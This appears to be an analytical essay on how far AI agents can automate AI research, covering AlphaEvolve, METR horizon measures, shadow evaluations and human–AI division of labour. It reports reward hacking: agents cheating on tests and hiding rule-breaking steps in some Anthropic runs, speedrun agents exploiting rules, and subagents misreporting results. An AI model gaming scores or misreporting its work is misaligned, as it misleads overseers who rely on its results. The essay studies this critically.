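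*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the rest of the cycle. AlphaEvolve combines an existing program from its database with a prompt, and a language model writes a modification. A computer compiles the new program and the evaluator scores it. Only correct programs with high scores go back into the database, where later cycles can build on them. To avoid filling the database with small variations on one idea, the system can evolve several populations separately or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short and long programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations and the evaluator selecting which survive.

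The language model's weights stay the same throughout, and so does the evaluator unless a person changes it. A better kernel doesn't directly make AlphaEvolve better at finding the next one. It can help indirectly if Google uses the kernel to train a better model and then puts that model into AlphaEvolve.

Google has used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, kernels for matrix multiplication and circuit design among AlphaEvolve's uses. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made an important kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. That is worth a lot of money to Google, but the feedback is weak, since 1% less training time will not make the next Gemini much better at finding kernels.

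Other groups soon built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source one that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. So the loop isn't hard to copy. Writing a good evaluator may be harder, because the search exploits whatever the evaluator rewards, including anything its author forgot to rule out. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematical research, and found that they spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions.

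### Speeding up and redirecting training

Anthropic regularly tests how much its models can speed up code that trains an AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

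The researcher would presumably get further with more time, so this doesn't mean that Mythos Preview is 13 times as good. Successive speed-ups multiply, so a 52-fold speed-up equals about 2.85 fourfold speed-ups in a row (4^2.85 ≈ 52). If each of those took a person four to eight hours, the whole job would take 11 to 23 hours. The true figure is probably higher, because people tend to find the easy improvements first, and some researchers might never reach a 52-fold speed-up. This is still an enormous change in 11 months. But such a large speed-up was possible only because the original code was very inefficient, and a company's most important training code probably isn't.

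Making code faster is engineering. Anthropic has also given its agents research problems that come with a score. One of these was weak-to-strong training, which asks how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. Researchers study it because people may one day have to supervise AIs that are more capable than they are. The score uses three measurements:

- W is how well the weak teacher does.
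- S is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers.
- M is how well the strong model does after training on the weak teacher's answers.

A method that scores M closes (M − W)/(S − W) of the gap, where W is the teacher's score and S is the score the strong model could reach. In Anthropic's project, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap and the agents closed 97%. If W were 60% and S were 80%, for example, those shares would correspond to scores of 64.6% and 79.4%.

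However, the agents' methods did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's production models, possibly because they depended on peculiarities of the models and data in the experiment. This is a serious weakness, because a company cares about the experiment mainly as a guide to its real models. The score measured only success in the experiment, so nothing in the process favoured methods that would also work elsewhere.

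Methods transferred better in a later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026). AI agents at Anthropic worked on ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced the faults, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. A Digital Trends article, *Anthropic just showed an early version of self-improving AI*, appears to describe the same work and reports that some of the methods also helped much larger models.

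In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It tested more than 50 ideas over about 60 hours and arrived at a training method that used about 2,400 examples. This method brought the early version much closer to the finished Opus 4.8 on those faults. The result is some evidence against Tomasik's claim that equals are hard to improve, since a weaker model improved a stronger one. This was possible because Sonnet 5 could measure the faults. However, Anthropic had already produced a version that behaved better, so Sonnet 5 was still catching up with its makers.

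Anthropic monitored 1,601 of these automated research runs and found cheating in 39, or about 2.4%. Some agents tried to game the tests, and some hid steps that broke the rules. Because cheating raises scores and the loop keeps high-scoring results, cheats could easily make up much more than 2.4% of the apparent winners if nobody caught them. People at Anthropic chose the faults and decided whether the results were good enough.

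### How long a task can be

These experiments all tested AI on a few problems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a much wider range of mostly software tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. To measure a task's length, METR has people attempt it with roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI, and usually averages the times of the successful attempts. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the horizon measures how long the work takes people, and the AI may finish it much faster.

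The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. They were also getting better at tasks that are hard to score, although METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

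The trend is more reliable than the number of hours. Long tasks are expensive to test on people, and when METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had only estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the normal variation between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 27 hours into about 12 or 62. Taking people's failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%.

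METR also points out that its human testers know much less about a task's background than someone who does similar work every day. That person would probably finish a "27-hour" task sooner, perhaps much sooner.

Horizons look much shorter on AI researchers' actual work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. These rates imply a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the tasks, models and ways of judging success differ, but the gap is large. One plausible reason, given in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that automatically scored tests tend to leave out the messiness of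 real work, even within computer science.

Both sets of numbers are rising quickly. Given the OpenAI figures, an AI with a 27-hour horizon probably could not take over a researcher's job for 27 hours at a time.

### When the budget grows

Time horizons also leave out most of the costs. In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon to help AI companies decide whether to spend their next dollar on an agent or a researcher. It is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. In earlier tests, agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, so the agent is the better buy only below the horizon.

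METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants can change almost anything about the training method. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The contest's training runs are very small compared with frontier training, but some of its inventions have spread. For example, many developers now use Muon, an algorithm for adjusting a model's weights.

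METR estimated the cost of human progress by interviewing two of the most successful contestants and having a language model judge the effort behind each record. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Surprisingly, this cost stayed about the same as the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. METR put the total human effort at about 1,650 hours, or $250,000.

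Six AI models then worked alone, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each could spend up to about $10,000 over five days and had 32 H100 chips for its experiments. The results were modest:

- GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Their scores went up, but only through random variation in the timings, and the gains vanished when METR tested the solutions again.
- The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300.
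- The two best were Opus 4.8, which cut the training time by about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5, which cut it by about 1%.

At METR's estimated price, $10,000 of human work would have produced about a 4% improvement. The agents therefore started with an advantage but lost it well before the money ran out.

The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the two best models' ideas were good enough to include, though these accounted for only 50–60% of the time saved. The maintainer particularly liked a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by measuring how long each training step took. But most of the changes were "mostly fiddling with knobs" and unlikely to help with other models. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variations, largely different combinations of the same few settings. Some changes exploited the rules, for instance by ending training as soon as the model first hit the target. These raised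 the score without making the training method much better.

METR explains the pattern with a model based on apple-picking. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples quickly and cheaply, leaving nothing for a second run to pick. A person climbs more slowly but can reach higher. A thousand copies of the agent could clear the low branches very fast, but they would reach the high ones only if some of them could think of a different kind of improvement.

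The same model helps to explain why the agents did so much better on Anthropic's test. The original code in that test still had plenty of room for easy improvements, whereas the contestants had already made NanoGPT training more than 20 times as fast and had probably found most of the easy ones. Frontier companies also employ experts to optimise their training code, so that code is probably more like NanoGPT's. But AlphaEvolve found a 23% improvement in a kernel that Google was already using, so people can miss improvements even in carefully optimised code.

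The dollar figures are very uncertain, because they depend on the assumed cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon for Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR thinks it probably underestimated the human effort, since it left out most of the time contestants spent thinking about ideas in general and all the work behind the research papers they borrowed from. A higher estimate would make the agents look better. The starting point also put the agents at a disadvantage, because an AI had already produced at least one of the earlier records and may have used up some of the easy improvements.

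The comparison includes the agents' computing costs but not the human contestants', which were small. Experiments made up 70–90% of most agents' spending, and METR thinks many of them were wasteful, but cheaper experiments would not have changed the result much. If an agent never gets beyond a 1.5% improvement, its horizon can't exceed $3,750 even with free experiments, because people could achieve the same improvement for that amount. The agent would need better ideas to extend its horizon further.

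The newest models METR tested were Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 had all come out by the time it reported the results. Anthropic says that Opus 5 uses 26% fewer steps for similar performance, but that mainly saves money. Its score on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI has to work out unfamiliar games without instructions, is more relevant. Opus 5 scored 30.2%, against 1.5% for Opus 4.8. If that skill helps an agent think of new kinds of improvement, the horizon on NanoGPT could already be much longer. METR's finding in November that models usually match or beat skilled people at optimisation also suggests a longer horizon, although those people had not spent two years on the same problem.

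METR expects the measure to stop working eventually, because it depends on agents' returns falling off faster than people's, so that the two curves cross. Once an agent can keep finding improvements as cheaply as people at any budget, the curves won't cross and there will be no horizon to measure. If that became true across all of frontier AI research, it would meet many existing definitions of automated AI research. But METR's method only works for problems that already have a score, and much of AI research doesn't have one.

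## Which parts of AI research does AI still do badly?

By 2026, AI agents could run most of AI researchers' experiments, but they were much worse at deciding which experiments were worth running and what the results meant. These weaknesses show up mainly on open-ended tasks, where there is no fixed score and the agent must also decide what counts as success. Tests that use such tasks usually rely on experts' opinions, so they are small, expensive and easy to dispute.

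### Two unpublished papers

One way to test an AI researcher is to have it write a paper and submit it to a conference. AI-written papers have already passed peer review, including one at a conference workshop in 2025. But passing is weak evidence of research ability, because acceptance depends partly on chance. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results suggest that a second committee would reject about half of the papers that the first accepts. AI can also write papers so quickly that a developer could submit many and announce only the acceptances. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours.

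Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried a different method, which they call shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answer. The people who wrote the paper had spent months on the same question, and they graded the agent's answer as if they were reviewing it for a conference.

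They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026:

- The Personas paper is about the stable patterns of behaviour that language models show. The agent had to find out whether these patterns break down into separate traits that researchers can measure and control by changing the model's weights.
- The TabPFN paper is about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as clinical records. These models become less accurate when new data differ from the examples they were given, and they give no warning. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but ignores harmless changes in the data.

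Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of API credit for the model, and a separate allowance of computing time for experiments. It could use the web, hand work to subagents, check its remaining time and money, and send drafts to several AI reviewers. The graders gave no hints about promising approaches. Kirgis and colleagues intervened to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline from five days to six, and ask for clearer versions of papers that were nearly unreadable.

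The agents handled the engineering very well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code that reproduces every result in their papers. When four rented machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent found that a system directory was missing and fixed the problem. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it each time. Kirgis et al. had surveyed colleagues beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

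The research was poor, and the graders clearly rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

Viet Nguyen, who graded the TabPFN paper, objected most to its logic. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. The alarm it recommended instead was very close to existing methods and did much worse on real changes in data than on artificial ones.

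David Africa, who graded the Personas paper, saw no good reason for the agent's choice of traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical). The agent mostly measured a trait by counting words associated with it. Since it had also trained the model on text typical of that trait, the count could overstate the agent's control over the model.

The agents had ideas at the start, but they struggled once the first ones ran into difficulty. Both graders said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches, and found a few minor results interesting. For example, the Personas agent trained a model to imitate only the style of a misbehaving AI, and the model did not start misbehaving more generally.

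### Five ways the agents went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and found five recurring failures:

- Misjudging the standard. The agents drew large conclusions from small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. The Personas agent planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. It got some positive results from the first method, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours.
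- Responding to criticism without new ideas. The AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws that the human graders later raised, and the agents' own reviewer never once recommended acceptance. The agents mostly reacted by adding caveats and claiming less. Africa noticed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one.
- Not starting again. The TabPFN agent gave up on six approaches in its first 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never tried a fundamentally different one. It wrote a paper about why the alarm couldn't work.
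- Wasting time and money. Both agents left more than half of their API credit unspent. One declared the project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.
- Forgetting instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, although the limit was nine. NeurIPS would have rejected them for that without a review.

The last two problems look fairly easy to fix. A program can count pages, and it can restart an agent that stops too soon. Kirgis and colleagues did something like this when they repeated the TabPFN task with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Whenever the agent stopped early, the scaffold sent it a critical review and restarted it.

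The second agent clearly improved on the first by finding real data to work with. The first had underspent, but this one spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it came to write the paper. Its experiments were again too small to support much, and it made no new contribution.

Kirgis and colleagues also asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the original scaffold after studying logs from some trial runs. It made sweeping changes based on single examples and missed the main problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine had improved its own scaffold, but it could test each new version on a coding benchmark. Testing a scaffold for open-ended research takes days and costs thousands of dollars, and someone then has to judge the resulting paper.

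The biggest limitations of these experiments are that they cover only two papers and that both the graders and the researchers running the tests may have been biased. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Several of the researchers were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. I doubt bias explains the low scores, because the AI reviewers made many of the same criticisms, and an agent that stops with most of its budget unspent has made a mistake regardless of who grades it.

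The choice of model matters more. Opus 4.8 was no longer among the strongest models when the results came out in August 2026. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's best model because the company had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research.

The agents also had six days to work on questions that had taken people months. More time probably wouldn't have helped, since they didn't use all the time they had, but more reasoning might have. In trial runs with its reasoning switched off, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote even worse papers.

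### Choosing between research ideas

Research taste is skill at choosing which problems, experiments and results deserve effort or trust. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested one part of it by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, the researchers felt confident and the two scores differed by at least two points.

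The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, or about 55 of them. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. The margin of error is roughly ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5 only just beat chance. Baig and colleagues could not distinguish any other model from guessing, not even Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at practical tasks.

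TASTE may not measure good judgement. The researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals, and it reached 77% partly because Baig and colleagues kept the clearest cases. Nobody carried out the proposed research to see which proposals worked, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks for disagreeing with them. A commenter on the LessWrong post about TASTE calculated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 did very little thinking and couldn't search the web.

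Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, as they seem to be, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Those 18 pairs offered two answers to the same question, and researchers often have to make that kind of choice. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well a proposal fits the question. But 18 pairs are far too few to be conclusive.

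*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested whether models can come up with good research proposals themselves. Six models read research published up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas. The researchers then compared these proposals with papers people published in 2026. The models chose tasks and methods similar to those in the papers, but rarely arrived at the same concrete approach.

An original idea would also count as a mismatch, so expert reviewers compared AI proposals with human papers without knowing which were which. They rated the AI proposals lower, especially on their chance of success, and gave the lowest ratings to the proposals least like any human paper. This fits the shadow evaluations, in which the agents started with sensible hypotheses but failed to develop them. But the comparison favours people, because the published ideas had already worked well enough to publish,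 while most of the human researchers' bad ideas from the same year never became papers.

### Choosing the next step

A test at Anthropic gave more encouraging results. Staff there took real sessions from early 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher took an unhelpful direction. They then showed various models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done.

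Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. These results don't show that Claude now has better research judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because all 129 moments were human mistakes. A model with worse judgement overall could still win many of these comparisons.

Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong. This time, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

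We can combine the two results to estimate how a model would do on a normal mixture of moments. If researchers go astray in a fraction p of those moments, and the 20% figure holds for Mythos Preview, its overall win rate would be 0.64p + 0.20(1 − p). It would win 31% of the comparisons if researchers went astray a quarter of the time, and would reach half only if they went astray 68% of the time.

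This calculation slightly understates the model's ability, because a suggestion as good as the researcher's doesn't count as a win. But a Claude judge may prefer the kind of suggestions Claude makes. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is probably the most useful result, since both models were tested on the same moments.

That rise need not conflict with the near-chance results on TASTE, because the tasks are quite different. A model choosing the next step in a debugging session has a lot of detail to work with, and it soon becomes clear whether the step helped. A research proposal may take months to produce results, so there are far fewer clear examples to learn from.

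### Finding out why an experiment failed

AI agents are very good programmers, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Its source is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). "Some" could mean a few or most, but the failures are notable because GPT-6 is much newer than the models in the shadow evaluations.

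Bugs in AI research can be unusually hard to notice. A faulty website usually shows an error, but a faulty training run may only produce a slightly worse model. The cause could be the data, the code, a badly chosen setting or the idea itself. Kong and colleagues point out that AI-written code can run without errors but implement the wrong algorithm. An agent that misses the mistake will report that a good idea failed.

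Agents do much better when the problem is obvious. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the incident and access to the computers. Claude tried one setting after another, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, instead of the usual two or three days. Claude could check each guess immediately by seeing whether the job crashed.

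### One project, stage by stage

The developers of a small Chinese language model have described how much they relied on AI at each stage of the work. *ZGCM-1* (2026), by the ZGCM Team, is about a model with seven billion parameters that they trained from scratch, using agents throughout. Nine of the main contributors rated the agents' autonomy in 11 kinds of work on this scale:

1. AI helps with individual steps.
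2. AI carries out procedures that people have specified.
3. AI adapts routine work, but people approve important decisions.
4. AI plans, runs and revises the work towards a goal that people have set.
5. AI also chooses the goals.

The team then agreed on an overall level for each kind of work.

| Work | Average rating | Range | Agreed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and monitoring experiments | 4.0 | 3–5 | 4 |
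| Deployment | 3.8 | 2–4 | 4 |
| Writing low-level routines for chips | 3.7 | 3–4 | 3 |
| Managing computing resources | 3.6 | 2–4 | 3 |
| Evaluating models | 3.6 | 1–4 | 3 |
| Finding data | 3.2 | 1–4 | 3 |
| Generating synthetic data | 3.1 | 3–4 | 3 |
| Cleaning data | 2.6 | 2–3 | 3 |
| Building training and inference software | 2.6 | 2–3 | 3 |
| Designing learning algorithms | 2.0 | 1–3 | 2 |
| Designing the model's architecture | 1.9 | 1–3 | 2 |

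The ratings are only opinions, and small differences between the averages don't mean much. One contributor put model evaluation at level 1, while seven put it at level 4. But all nine rated the two design tasks at level 3 or lower, and only one of the 99 ratings was a 5.

AI gets low ratings for design even though Anthropic's agents have invented training methods that beat experienced researchers' ideas. Those agents had small models and a score to aim for. The ZGCM team also had scores when it chose an architecture, but they took a lot of computing to get and didn't settle the question. The team trained several designs on 10 billion tokens (pieces of text) each. One design made slightly fewer errors and another was slightly faster, so the team had to decide which mattered more. It chose the faster one and trained the final model on more than four trillion tokens, over 400 times as many as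 in the test. A design that looks good in a small test may not be the best at that scale.

The ratings also measure how much the agents did on their own, rather than how well they could have done it. A bad architecture can waste an entire training run, so researchers might sensibly choose the architecture themselves even if an AI could choose equally well. The team did find a weakness in the agents' judgement when it used them to build a test of basic abilities. Left to themselves, the agents could repeat their earlier assumptions and overlook related errors, so people had to keep checking the questions and the scoring.

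### Could companies automate AI research early?

Chan and colleagues think AI companies may automate AI research before most other work. Their group includes staff at OpenAI and Anthropic as well as academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. If they are right, the first AI that matches people across most intellectual work could be unusually good at improving AI. They give four reasons:

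- AI research is mostly digital.
- It has many clear measures of success.
- A company that automated it would gain a large advantage over its competitors.
- AI companies have more data about their own work than anyone else, and know more about it.

The first reason, that AI research is mostly digital, explains why AI might automate it before nursing or plumbing, but law and accounting are mostly digital too. A better reason is that success is easier to measure in AI research. A lawyer may never learn whether a different strategy would have won a case, while an AI researcher can train two models and compare them. This is true even of architecture design, although each comparison can be very expensive. If experiments became cheaper, or small ones predicted the results of large ones better, more of AI research would suit the agents' strengths.

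AI companies have incentives and data that could help AI improve at the parts of research that have no obvious score. A company has records of what its researchers tried, what they abandoned and what eventually worked. Anthropic built its next-step test from records like these, and a company could also use them to train a model's judgement. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI systems were better than people, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas would work. This is a fairer test of taste than agreement with experts, because the predictions can be checked against experimental results.

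Anthropic also argues that AI may eventually acquire taste, just as it learned to explain jokes. In its view, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on the kind of open-ended research in the two papers they used.

A company might also train agents by rewarding research that AI reviewers approve of, if the reviewers' verdicts were reliable. In the shadow evaluations, AI reviewers criticised the papers much better than the agents improved them. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The near-chance scores on TASTE are another reason to doubt that current models could judge research reliably.

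The case for early automation is therefore strong for engineering and for research whose results can be scored quickly and reliably. For choosing research directions and recognising when a project has failed, the case rests mostly on incentives and a few signs of improvement. None of these tests compared AI research with other professions, so they can't show which profession AI will master first.

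The standard an AI has to reach also differs between jobs. An AI needs to match a typical bookkeeper to take over most bookkeeping, but it has to match some of the best people in a very competitive field to take over frontier AI research. The agents that failed the shadow evaluations were already far better at AI research than a typical person, who could not have run the experiments at all. AI could therefore replace bookkeepers before AI researchers, even if its lead over ordinary people is bigger in AI research than in bookkeeping.

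## What do human researchers supply, and how is the work divided?

AI companies still use their models mainly to help human researchers. In November 2026, METR published an 11-week investigation of AI research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that people remained in control and that much of the speed-up came from their using models as research assistants. METR also saw "some signs" that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized another of METR's conclusions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that AI can't yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

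But people can be in charge of work that an AI could have done alone. To predict how long they will stay involved, we need to know why they are involved now.

### Skill, information and permission

A company may need a person for a piece of research because the AI lacks one of these:

- Skill. The AI has everything the researcher has and still does the job worse. Better models would end this need.
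- Information. The AI could do the job if it knew what the researcher knows. Someone can end this need by writing things down or giving the AI access to records, without improving the model at all.
- Permission. The AI could do the job, but the company or the law reserves it for a person. This need ends when somebody changes the rule, and a more capable AI might make people less willing to change it.

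A company could find out which of them is missing. It could give the model the researcher's notes and ask what it would decide, without acting on the answer. If the model's decisions are still worse than the researcher's, it lacks skill. If they are just as good and the company still wants a person to sign off, it lacks only permission. The published evidence is less direct than that, but it suggests a main reason for each thing people supply:

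| What people supply | What the AI mainly lacks | What would end the need |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Skill, and permission for choices that commit the company | Better judgement, and managers willing to let an AI set goals |
| Defining success | Information and skill | A way to learn what people want before they have spelled it out |
| Choosing among experiments | Skill | Better predictions of which experiments will pay off |
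| Noticing dead ends | Skill | Agents that abandon a failing approach and start again |
| Deciding which results to trust | Skill, and permission to approve results | More reliable judgement, and independent checks that people accept |
| Unwritten knowledge of the organisation | Information | Better records, and access to them |
| Authority over compute and release | Permission | A decision by the company or a government |

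There is fairly strong evidence that current AI lacks skill at choosing problems. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps in its judgement about goals. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic also rated the model "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers".

However, the way a project is set up can make people look more necessary than they are. In Anthropic's work on weak-to-strong training, the agents designed every experiment, working for 800 hours in total and using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, but the agents never had the chance to do either. Even an AI with excellent judgement might not get to choose what to work on, because that choice depends partly on what a company wants to sell and which risks it will accept,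 and its managers may prefer to make those decisions themselves.

Defining success often requires information that doesn't exist yet. Experts had to spend months discovering the right constraints and scoring rules for AlphaEvolve, so an AI could not have looked them up.

AI agents seem to miss dead ends because they lack the skill to notice them. The agent that gave up on designing an alarm for the TabPFN paper had plenty of time and complete records of its failed experiments, and it did not need to wait for anyone's approval. Tests of research judgement suggest that models also lack skill in choosing among experiments, although they are improving at picking the next step.

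Deciding which results to trust also takes skill, but even if an AI had that skill, it would still matter whether it was allowed to decide. Some of Anthropic's automated researchers cheated on their tests, so the company has good reason not to let an agent approve its own work. A separate AI could approve it, but someone would have to decide whether to trust that AI.

The best evidence about unwritten knowledge is Anthropic's August 2025 survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers, 53 of whom it also interviewed (Anthropic, 2025). One engineer described a "cold start problem". The engineer knew a lot about the team's code that Claude didn't, and doing some jobs was quicker than explaining it all. Staff also kept for themselves design decisions that depended on "taste" or on knowing the organisation. Many expected to hand over more as the models improved.

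AI can also make this kind of knowledge harder to share. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) suggests that a team may break into silos if its members each develop their ideas in private sessions with a model, and it proposes tools that connect those sessions and expose disagreements. Anthropic's staff had already noticed that they were taking questions to Claude first that they used to ask one another. A company that wants its AI to know what its researchers know may therefore have to collect that knowledge from many separate conversations.

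Whether an AI controls compute and model releases depends almost entirely on what its company permits. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies keep a list of what their AI systems may do and the level of human approval each action needs. It also proposes that companies survey staff about AI's part in high-stakes decisions, such as setting research priorities, starting training runs and releasing models. Unlike test scores, the list and survey results would show whether a company had handed a decision to AI.

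### Who decides what

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives a rough measure of how people and AI divide decisions. It covers about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model identified the important decisions in each session. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished), and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions (such as which files to change and what code to write).

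These were ordinary users, and few of them were doing AI research. The percentages also measure what people delegated, which may be less than Claude could have handled. When Claude made most of the planning decisions as well, it took about 16 actions per instruction, compared with about eight when the user kept control of execution.

Users who understood the task better had more success with Claude. Anthropic had a model rate each user's expertise in the task at hand, so an accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert by telling Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script had to enforce. Claude took about 12 actions per instruction from an expert and about five per instruction from a novice. Anthropic could verify success in 15% of novices' sessions, compared with 28–33% for users at the intermediate level or above. Working in software mattered much less. In sessions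 that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

People seem to contribute mainly by knowing the problem, and a working knowledge of it gets them most of the benefit. This is only a correlation, and the expertise rating may be partly circular. The model rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, which could depend on how well the session was going.

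If the same pattern holds in AI research, a company might need fewer leading experts to direct its agents than it needed to do the work by hand. But for most of the tasks in the study, somebody already knew how to recognise the answer. At the frontier of AI research, a working knowledge may not be enough to tell a promising direction from a bad one.

### From a crash to a fix

Sometimes a person has to supply very little. While training jobs at Anthropic were crashing, an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster, and Claude traced the problem to one debugging option. It showed that the option was the cause by reproducing the crash reliably, then confirmed a fix. The work took two hours instead of two to three days, which makes Claude eight to 12 times as fast if a day means eight working hours. That speedup is an estimate, since nobody did the same job without Claude.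 Anthropic also presumably picked an example that went well.

The engineer supplied some information and, more importantly, permission to work on live systems, where a bad change could have made things worse. Claude supplied the method. Neither had to choose a problem or define success, because jobs were crashing and the crashes had to stop. The case is therefore good evidence that an AI can figure out an unfamiliar system on its own, which was the difficulty behind the cold start problem, but much weaker evidence about whether an AI could decide what to research.

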